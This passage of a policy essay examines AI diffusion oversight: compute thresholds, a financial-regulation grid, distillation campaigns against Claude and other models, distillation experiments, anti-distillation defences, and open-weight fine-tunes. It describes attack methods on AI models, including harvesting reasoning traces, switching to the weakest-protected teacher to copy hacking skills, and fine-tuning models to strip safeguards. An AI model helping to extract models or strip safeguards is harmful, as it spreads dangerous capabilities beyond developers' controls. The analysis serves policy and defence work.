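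The coordinator would then track the growth of the most important laboratories' combined score. When the score grew quickly, requirements would tighten for all of them. Bank regulators have a similar tool, an extra capital requirement they can raise when credit grows unusually fast relative to the economy.

However, the score would be a poor guide to diffusion. A distilled student model has a small C unless "effective" computation includes the teacher's. And because A and R are relative to the leaders, an old model's score falls as the leaders advance. For example, a model's A drops from 0.8 to 0.4 when the most independent system becomes twice as independent, but the model can still do as much harm as before. Mehta also leaves noncompliant firms and rogue actors to export controls and other tools.

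The paper acknowledges that the banking comparison fails in places. An AI laboratory has no balance sheet of abilities to audit, no market constantly reprices its risk, and no central bank can rescue the system if the safeguards fail. Mehta anticipates the objection that such scores would give false assurance and replies that a pilot would calibrate and test them. That is a fair answer for a pilot, but nobody yet knows whether the scores track danger.

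### The IMF's grid

Financial regulators have argued for much longer about whether to supervise companies or activities. *Shadow Banking Around the Globe* (Valckx, Amidzic and colleagues, 2014), a chapter of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report, presents the choice as a grid, with types of firm down the side and activities along the top. A rule for one type of firm covers a row, so it misses an activity that moves to another type of firm. A rule for one activity covers a column, so it misses firms that switch to a different activity with much the same result.

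In 2003 Croatia capped the growth of bank lending, and bank lending slowed. But the loans and leases of domestic leasing companies grew by more than 100 per cent that year, and by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. The government did not extend the cap to the funding of leasing companies until 2007.

The grid below does the same for AI, using invented cases and two assumed rules. The company rule covers developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, and the distillation rule covers anyone who trains a model on a closed model's answers without permission.

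| Firm | Large training run | Distilling a closed model | Fine-tuning open weights | Renting out chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Trains a new flagship model: company rule | Copies a rival's coding skill: both rules | Adapts a foreign open model: company rule | Rents out spare chips: company rule |
| Small developer | Trains one large model for $140 million: neither | Trains a $1 million student: distillation rule | Removes a model's refusals: neither | Rents out spare chips: neither |
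| Compute rental broker | Trains a model on idle chips: neither | Copies a chatbot for its customers: distillation rule | Sells a tuned open model: neither | Supplies a foreign laboratory: neither |

Half the cases fall outside both rules, and firms could also move from one case to another. A large developer that would rather not report on a model could pay an independent start-up to fine-tune it. A start-up that could no longer distil a closed model could distil an open model that someone else had distilled from the closed one.

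### Firms outside the line

Supervising companies has a poor record of dealing with activity that moves outside the rules. Before 2007, much lending moved beyond the bank rules. The insurer AIG sold its credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, through a subsidiary that had no insurance licence and so escaped state insurance regulation. Lending has moved outside the bank rules again since the crisis. Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman, in *Transformed Intermediation*, argue that the rapid growth of nonbank lenders is consistent with avoiding the tighter bank rules, while banks continue to fund those lenders.

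A developer could do a lot without reaching the billion-dollar trigger. The small distilled student described earlier cost about $1 million to train, a thousandth of that amount. At the same assumed chip speed and rental price, even a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Salaries and experiments would add a good deal, but a lean developer could still exceed California's training threshold while staying under the spending trigger. A broker that does no AI research would never reach the trigger. A large developer in Beijing would reach it, but American officials could not inspect that company.

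*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls generic thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable" because a small firm can have an influential model, and gives DeepSeek as an example. It also warns that such thresholds may cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. A trigger based on AI spending would mostly avoid covering those companies, but it could still miss small firms with influential models.

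Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with companies that split themselves up to stay under a limit. Under banking law, for instance, regulators look at whether the same people control the pieces. They expect such attempts to be obvious because there are so few developers near the frontier. Their argument covers subsidiaries, but not independent firms.

They take the problem of wider spread more seriously. They concede that company supervision might not be enough if dangerous abilities reached many firms behind the frontier, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those firms. They suggest a separate regime if the number of such firms were manageable, and heavy investment in resilience if it were not. Like Pilz and colleagues, they would still supervise the leading companies, where they expect new kinds of danger,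 but their concession gives up the claim that changing the unit of oversight solves the problem of uncounted channels.

Supervising the large companies could still reveal something about the small ones. If a small company distills a closed model, that model's developer has records of the accounts and requests used. A supervisor with access to the developer's whole business could ask for those records, though it would learn nothing from them about someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights.

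### What activity rules need to know

A rule about distillation or fine-tuning would apply to firms of any size, which matters when many small firms do the same risky thing. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) gives the example of American mortgage lenders before the crisis. Many were too small to threaten the system alone, so a rule for large firms would not have covered them, but they did great damage together because their business models were almost identical.

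Rules for an activity are hard to enforce because the regulator has to find everyone engaged in it. A regulator can quickly list the companies that spend $1 billion on AI research. To enforce a distillation rule, it would have to know who was training models and whose models' answers they were using. Kress and colleagues add that officials find it much harder to recognise a risky activity in advance than a risky firm. They also think activity rules need a single regulator with authority and data across the whole market, which American finance lacks. American AI oversight lacks one too. The Commerce Department oversees chip exports, while state law sets developers' duties.

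Cloud providers could supply some of the information. Goemans and colleagues consider three methods: checking customers' identities, scanning some of their work for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. Identity checks may conflict with privacy rules. Scanning is hardest where a customer rents bare machines and runs its own software. Unusual patterns may not stand out if legitimate customers also use a lot of computing. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together, so that a suspicious result from one would justify a closer look with another. But they say nobody has studied in depth whether this is practical or legal.

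Activity rules can also apply too widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions such as hiring. By their reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm chose who saw the ad.

American financial regulators have not settled the question either. After the crisis, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of senior regulators, singled out four nonbank firms for extra supervision. Two of them, AIG and GE Capital, restructured to escape it, which suggests that the threat of such supervision can make firms reduce their risks. The council later released all four. In 2019 it adopted a policy of addressing risky activities before individual firms, which it replaced in 2023. According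 to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a 2026 proposal would generally restore the 2019 approach and single out a firm only where activity rules did not deal with the risk.

Kress and colleagues think this choice is a mistake, because each kind of rule covers some of what the other misses. Valckx and colleagues agree, and suggest that officials look for risks mainly by activity but regulate both activities and firms. They would also define the rows and columns broadly, for example with one column for all lending that relies on short-term funding instead of one for commercial paper. An AI version might have a single column for any training that takes an ability from an existing model, whether by distillation or fine-tuning. Officials would need figures to put in it, which can take years to collect. When the IMF chapter appeared, seven years after the run on conduits, most countries still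 lacked even totals for many shadow banking activities.

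## How much capability distillation carries

There are many published figures on distillation, nearly all from American companies and agencies. They count requests to a teacher model but don't measure how much the student model improved. The case for treating distillation as a loophole in the chip controls depends on that improvement. How much the student can improve depends first on what its developer gets back from each request.

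### From probabilities to text

At each step, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. The original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, trains the student model to match all of those probabilities. The Google researchers designed it for images and speech, as Toner told the Senate, but it also works for text.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.02, and spread the last 0.01 over all the other tokens. Training adjusts the student to reduce

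L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student therefore learns the right answer, and also learns that Sydney is a far more reasonable mistake than Tuesday.

An API customer normally receives only the token that the model chose. If that was Canberra, the formula shrinks to

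L = −log q(Canberra)

and the information about Sydney is lost. The original method therefore doesn't work through an API, as Lambert pointed out in Interconnects. A customer could ask the same question 1,000 times and get Sydney about 70 times, but would have paid for 1,000 answers to learn what one set of probabilities contains. Some APIs used to return probabilities along with the text. Many providers have restricted this because it helps people extract models, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

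Distillation now mostly means training a student model on text that a stronger model wrote. The simplest version uses finished answers. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, can teach more. For a long calculation, the answer alone gives the student one number to imitate, while the trace gives it every step, perhaps thousands of tokens, and a method it can try on other problems. Anthropic and OpenAI now show customers summaries of these traces instead of the originals.

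The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A grade contains far less information than a page of reasoning, but it applies to the student's own mistakes.

### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges (requests with their replies) to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek collected reasoning and used Claude as a grader. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's ability to code and operate other software. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee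 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, reports much larger figures. The last column of the table shows each count from that report divided by the number of days it covers, taking May to July as 92 days.

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
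|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No figure | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | No figure | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | No figure | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |

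The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. DeepSeek's position changed the most. Lambert had dismissed its earlier 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter, which was reasonable at the time, but DeepSeek made eighty times as many in two weeks of July.

Not every exchange becomes a training example, though. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of its Kimi model, nearly 300,000 times in one ten-day stretch. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but part of the traffic was only customer service. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build the software it uses to develop models, which may well have sped up its research but is different from training on Claude's answers.

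In other ways the counts are too low. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and those purchases aren't included in its count. Anthropic also can't count a campaign it fails to notice, or one aimed at another company's model. All the figures come from Anthropic, which says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence but has an obvious stake in the resulting policy.

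### The agencies' advisory

The American accusations of 8 September come from a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, third-party aggregators and proxy resellers.

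Their strongest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these firms' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

The advisory's dates don't fit together. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the listed teachers came later:

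- Claude 3.7 in February 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025
- Grok 4 in July 2025
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025

None of these could have been a teacher for the original V3 or R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies gave. Most likely, the agencies meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept releasing updates under both names through 2025. The list may be accurate for those versions, but it isn't evidence about the January 2025 release, which did more than any other to persuade people that a Chinese developer had nearly caught up. Of the twelve teachers, only some of the GPT-4 models were available in time to help train that release.

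Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so training on its answers involves no restricted capability. The agencies also repeat the disputed claim that Moonshot used Fable to train Kimi K3.

Despite these errors, Anthropic's detailed counts and OpenAI's complaints of the same conduct are evidence that the campaigns took place. But their size is weak support for the word "core". A laboratory might send 20 million requests because its models would be poor without the answers, or because the answers are cheap and save its staff some time.

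In February, Lambert thought that distillation was not a "crucial factor" in what the Chinese models learned after their initial training, and that its effect on how far they trailed would be hard to measure. He called the benefits "jagged", meaning that a laboratory with no training process of its own for some skill can improve a great deal by copying a good teacher model, while the same effort may bring nothing elsewhere. He was working from the February figures and might have put it differently after September's. Still, his account allows for the possibility that distillation might matter a lot for coding agents and very little for the rest of a model, which the agencies' wording does not.

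Lambert also gives a reason to doubt that a student model must stay behind its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus.

### The arithmetic

Some of the dispute comes down to quantities. Lambert assumes that each exchange with Claude ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, which is plausible when a model reads through program files. Moonshot and MiniMax together made 16.4 million exchanges in the February count:

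16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

For comparison, the worked examples used to train Olmo 3 totaled 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. The two firms therefore had enough text for this stage of training even at the lower estimate.

Training on it takes very little computing. Suppose the student uses 32 billion parameters for each token and goes through 400 billion tokens of Claude's text once. By the formula used for the thresholds,

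C = 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP

This much computation is under a hundredth of the European threshold for systemic risk and under a thousandth of California's. It is even below the European Commission's 10²³ test for a general-purpose model. It would cost about $107,000 at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. If the student's original training covered 15 trillion tokens, the distillation would add less than 3 per cent to the computation, so a regulator who knew the exact total would still see nothing unusual.

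At 2 operations per parameter for each token, a teacher that uses an assumed 200 billion parameters would need 1.6 × 10²³ operations to process 400 billion tokens, about twice what the student needs to learn from them. The American company's chips perform those operations, which illustrates on a small scale Lambert's remark that distillation is a shortcut to more compute. The total is still far less than training a leading model requires. Most of the value lies in the quality of the text, which the student's developer could not have produced on its own chips without a model as good as Claude.

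The September volumes don't change the conclusion about thresholds. At the same length per exchange, 190 million exchanges contain 1.9 to 4.75 trillion tokens. If a single firm had trained the same student on every token, it would have used at most 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. The real figure must be lower, because five firms shared the exchanges and much of the traffic was not training data.

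### What students gained in experiments

Distillation helps a student model that starts out much weaker than its teacher. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a small model that could continue text but had not learned to follow instructions, on 52,000 requests and answers produced with GPT-3.5. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as its teacher, according to the summary in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026). It did not acquire the rest of GPT-3.5's knowledge and skill.

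Jiang's own experiment started with a much stronger student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and both are open models from Alibaba. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general instructions, and trained the student on them in three passes. In a second version, Jiang trained the student on only the final answers in mathematics, only the code in programming, and only the last paragraph of other replies.

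| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 68.4% | 94.5% | 8.04 |
| Student trained on full answers | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Student trained on final answers only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |
| Teacher | 78.4% | 98.8% | 8.44 |

Full answers made almost no difference. The student's scores fell by 3 problems out of 500 in mathematics and about 5 out of 164 in programming, and both falls could be chance. The teacher was ahead by only 10 points in mathematics and 4 in programming, which left the student little to gain, and it answered with its long reasoning mode switched off. The experiment is good evidence that training a capable student on a stronger model's answers doesn't automatically improve it, but much weaker evidence about the effect of 16 million exchanges with a frontier model.

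The drop to 31.4 per cent is more striking. Jiang attributes it to the student seeing only answers and so learning to skip the working it needs. That is probably part of the reason, but another result casts some doubt on the data. When Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's replies, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. The teacher had already solved those problems, so removing the working should not have changed whether its answers were correct. The program that extracted the final answers may often have kept the wrong fragment, or kept the answer in a form that the marking software did not recognise. If the training examples had the same fault, many of them taught the student wrong answers.

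Better evidence on reasoning comes from the companies. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A student trained on the full reasoning traces solved 80.4 per cent, and one trained on summaries of them solved 71.8 per cent, a difference of 43 problems. This difference measures only the value of full traces over summaries. Measuring the value of distillation as a whole would also require the same student's score without training on Claude's output.

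*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security work. Student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, and they kept the advantage after a light round of reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation matters less once developers rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but this result suggests that the advantage survives at least a little of it. The leading Chinese developers do a great deal of reinforcement learning, and the advantage might shrink with more training.

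Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The finished model nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at producing working exploits, but Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. Either one of the models Zhipu distilled was about as good at this, or Zhipu's own work accounted for the rest of GLM-5.3's ability.

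### Whether safeguards come across

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. This must be true of some safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests to Claude and its replies. These are separate programs on Anthropic's servers, so training a model on Claude's text would not reproduce them.

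Refusals, by contrast, can carry over to a student model because they are text. A student trained on a thousand refusals to explain nerve agents will tend to refuse as well, unless its developer first removes them from the training data. Developers can be selective about which limits their models learn. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write answers to politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

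Evidence from finished models is suggestive but hard to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed most of the time, but a developer that had never distilled anything could also release a model with weak safeguards. Anthropic's September report draws a conclusion about transfer but doesn't compare how often a teacher model and its student refuse. A fair test would train one student on a teacher's replies, including refusals, and another on the same replies with the refusals removed, then compare both with the same model before distillation.

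The September report also has a more worrying finding, if it holds up. Anthropic says its own research shows that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The report gives no figures for the size of this effect. If it is large, a company could refuse every dangerous question and still pass on much of the ability to answer them.

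A teacher model's safeguards limit what others can copy from it directly. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which they judged less well protected. Fable's safeguards worked, but hacking skills overall were only as well protected as they were in the capable model on sale with the weakest safeguards.

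### Altering the answers

The three agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, so that the text is less useful as training data. Jiang tested some simple ways to do this. When another model rewrote every answer, even very freely, the student scored 69.4 per cent in mathematics, slightly more than with the original answers. When 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong, the student still scored 66.6 per cent, while the score of the answers customers would have received fell by nearly a quarter.

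Jiang concludes that such defences mostly fail. The results support this less strongly than they appear to, because distillation had not improved the student, so the defences had no gain to remove. The methods would need testing on a student that learns something from its teacher.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from having a model rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it stays correct and readable but is poor training material. This cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent without making the teacher's own answers less accurate. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they learned the damaged reasoning better. The same method can hide a mark in the text that later shows up in the student. Ma and colleagues, like Jiang, assume a distiller who trains on whatever the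 teacher returns. Libon and colleagues show that a defence can look effective against one assumed attacker and fail against a slightly more capable one, and they warn that such results could falsely reassure companies and regulators.

Honest customers whom the company suspects by mistake also get altered replies. They could not tell that their answers had become less useful, which seems worse than an open refusal.

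### Keeping the reasoning back

On 12 October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls this early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's figure as "10 to 100 times" fewer tokens.

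Anthropic limits what customers can do with Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that look like attempts to extract it, and tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

Some of the burden falls on honest customers. 许 reports that some developers have to rewrite software that depends on Claude, and that the system wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. If customers made 10 million honest requests in a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 mistaken blocks. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake.

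Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue, on traffic of trillions of tokens. That traffic is of the same order of magnitude as the estimate above for the September campaigns, so the assumed length of an exchange is probably not far wrong. The lost revenue also shows why a company might prefer to do nothing, since distillers are paying customers and defences cost money to build.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. The first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions often appears in its reasoning, and a customer who can't read it may find out only after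 the agent has deleted something. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduces safety for people who have nothing to do with distillation.

The reductions are large, but what remains may still be useful. A 90 per cent cut would have left Moonshot and MiniMax with 40 billion of their 400 billion tokens, twice as much as Olmo 3 used for its worked examples. A 99 per cent cut would have left 4 billion, which might improve a narrow skill but not much more. At the September volumes, even a 99 per cent cut would leave the five firms with between 19 and 48 billion tokens in total. These estimates are rough because they treat all the text as reasoning. Anthropic can also measure only the harvesting it recognises, so if a distiller has found a new method, the measured reductions would overstate the real ones.

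### What the next Chinese models could show

The defences make it possible to test the two views. If distillation is the core of these firms' strategy, losing nine-tenths or more of the reasoning they collect should slow them down. A developer whose models have trailed the American ones by six months should trail by noticeably more a year from now, especially in coding and the use of software tools, which the campaigns targeted most. If the gap stays at six months, Lambert's view becomes much more plausible.

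The first models to appear will be poor evidence of the result, because a model released this winter may have trained on answers collected in the summer, and a developer can reuse text it has already stored. Distillers can also switch to whichever American company has the weakest defences, or to open models, whose reasoning anyone can collect. Steady progress would show that these firms don't depend on fresh data from Claude, but they might still depend on a teacher model.

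A slowdown would be just as hard to explain. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so several of the same companies may lose computing power and training data at once. Comparing skills would help separate the two causes. A chip shortage should slow progress in most skills that models learn through reinforcement learning, including mathematics. Losing Claude's reasoning as training data should do little harm in mathematics, where Lambert says there are now many good teacher models, and more harm in the skills where Claude stood out.

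Comparing firms would also help. Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with Claude and Xiaomi about 400,000, so if Claude's answers mattered a great deal, losing them would hurt Alibaba more, though it also has more money and staff to replace them. The firms could answer the question directly by training the same model with and without the American data, but they have little reason to publish the result.

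## What open weights and their fine-tunes add

Distillers use false accounts because the strongest American models are closed. Anyone willing to accept slightly older capabilities can download an open-weight model and modify it without asking. The original model is easy to notice because its developer announces it and outsiders soon test it. Other people's modified versions are much harder to track, since nobody has to report one unless the change is enormous.

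### Changing a downloaded model

Fine-tuning often leaves the original file untouched. One popular method freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. Suppose one table of weights in the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. Training produces two thin tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, whose product is a correction to the full table:

W′ = W + BA

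Together, B and A contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as the table they correct. A developer can share the add-on without the model, and anyone who has the model can attach it.

Merging models needs no further training. If two people fine-tune the same model, one for chemistry and the other for coding, a third can average the two sets of weights, number by number, and often get some of both skills. Compression usually means storing each weight less precisely. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion weights, which take up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 118 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed version runs on fewer chips.

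People can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that probes networks, without changing its weights. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Connecting a published tool to a published model takes no training, so it adds no training compute that would count toward a threshold.

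### The law on modified models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only above the one-third threshold described earlier. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carried systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it didn't. A modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification, for example by documenting the new training data.

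Alpaca, the Stanford model mentioned earlier, learned to follow instructions without coming near that line. Meta had trained the original model, LLaMA-7B, on a trillion tokens. The Stanford researchers went through their 52,000 examples three times. At a generous 500 tokens an example, that makes

3 × 52,000 × 500 = 78 million tokens

The model used all its parameters for every token in both the original training and the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning's share of computation equals its share of tokens, 0.0078 per cent. Fine-tuning took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, against 4.2 × 10²² for the original training. The researchers would have needed more than 4,000 times as much fine-tuning to count as providers under the European guideline.

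A modifier can do much more training when the original model is larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A third of that would cost about $2.7 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, so a firm could spend $2 million on further training without becoming a provider.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold by total computing power instead of a ratio, so even a small fine-tune can take a model over it. If a developer trained a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10²⁴, the total would pass the threshold of 10²⁶, although the fine-tuning added only 2 per cent. It is doubtful whether the law would cover a different firm that did only the fine-tuning, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

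Both rules depend on the size of the original model, and until recently the best open models were fairly small by this measure. The table gives Epoch AI's size estimates and the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
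| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

None of the four open models reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and used roughly eleven times as much computation (Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative). Anyone fine-tuning one of these models therefore started from a model that the threshold did not cover. The latest open models are larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and may well be above the threshold.

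California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with derivatives directly. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it defined a "covered model derivative" to include copies of a covered model that were unmodified, changed by means other than fine-tuning, or combined with other software. A fine-tune that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million would itself have been a covered model. The definition included almost everything a person can do to a downloaded file. But an original model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, so the bill would not have applied to copies of the open models in the table.

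### Counting the descendants

Most public fine-tunes are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). That total includes original models, but derivatives probably make up most of it because few organisations can afford to train a capable language model from scratch.

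The number of models is a poor measure of their ability. Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded text-generation models, some were about 400 times larger than others. Half of the ten were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which suggests that new abilities reach downloaders quickly.

Downloads are also a rough guide to use, because one company may download the same file hundreds of times as it starts new machines, while another downloads it once and copies it to every office. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Hugging Face also relies largely on uploaders to name the model they started from, although technical tests can sometimes identify it. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often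 modified several times by different people in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for any harm. They also found thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

The public count leaves out fine-tunes that companies keep private, and these may matter more than the public ones. A company that adapts a model to its own customer records has good reason not to upload the result.

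### Chinese models in American products

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) and Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security Committee), spent seven months investigating private use of this kind. They sent document requests to Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and published their report on 20 November 2026.

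Airbnb told US lawmakers that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

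Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so an official looking for Chinese AI in American trade or payment records would have missed both companies. Guests who wrote to Airbnb had no obvious way of knowing which model was answering.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs compare the trend with small American carriers' purchases of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which continued after Congress had warned against them. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks AI models will be worse, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. A renamed model has no equivalent of the serial number that lets an inspector identify a radio on a tower.

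This point about tracing is stronger than some of the report's other claims. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models, but the companies' answers can't establish China's motive. The three companies are also only examples, so their answers don't show how common such use is. And the committees themselves say that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

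The investigation does show that the information exists, since Airbnb and DoorDash knew what they were running and told the committees when asked. One group of recommendations in the report is headed "Know What Is Running".

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two to ten months, and much of the variation comes from differences in method.

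*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which is designed for comparing models over time. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as a given open model to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

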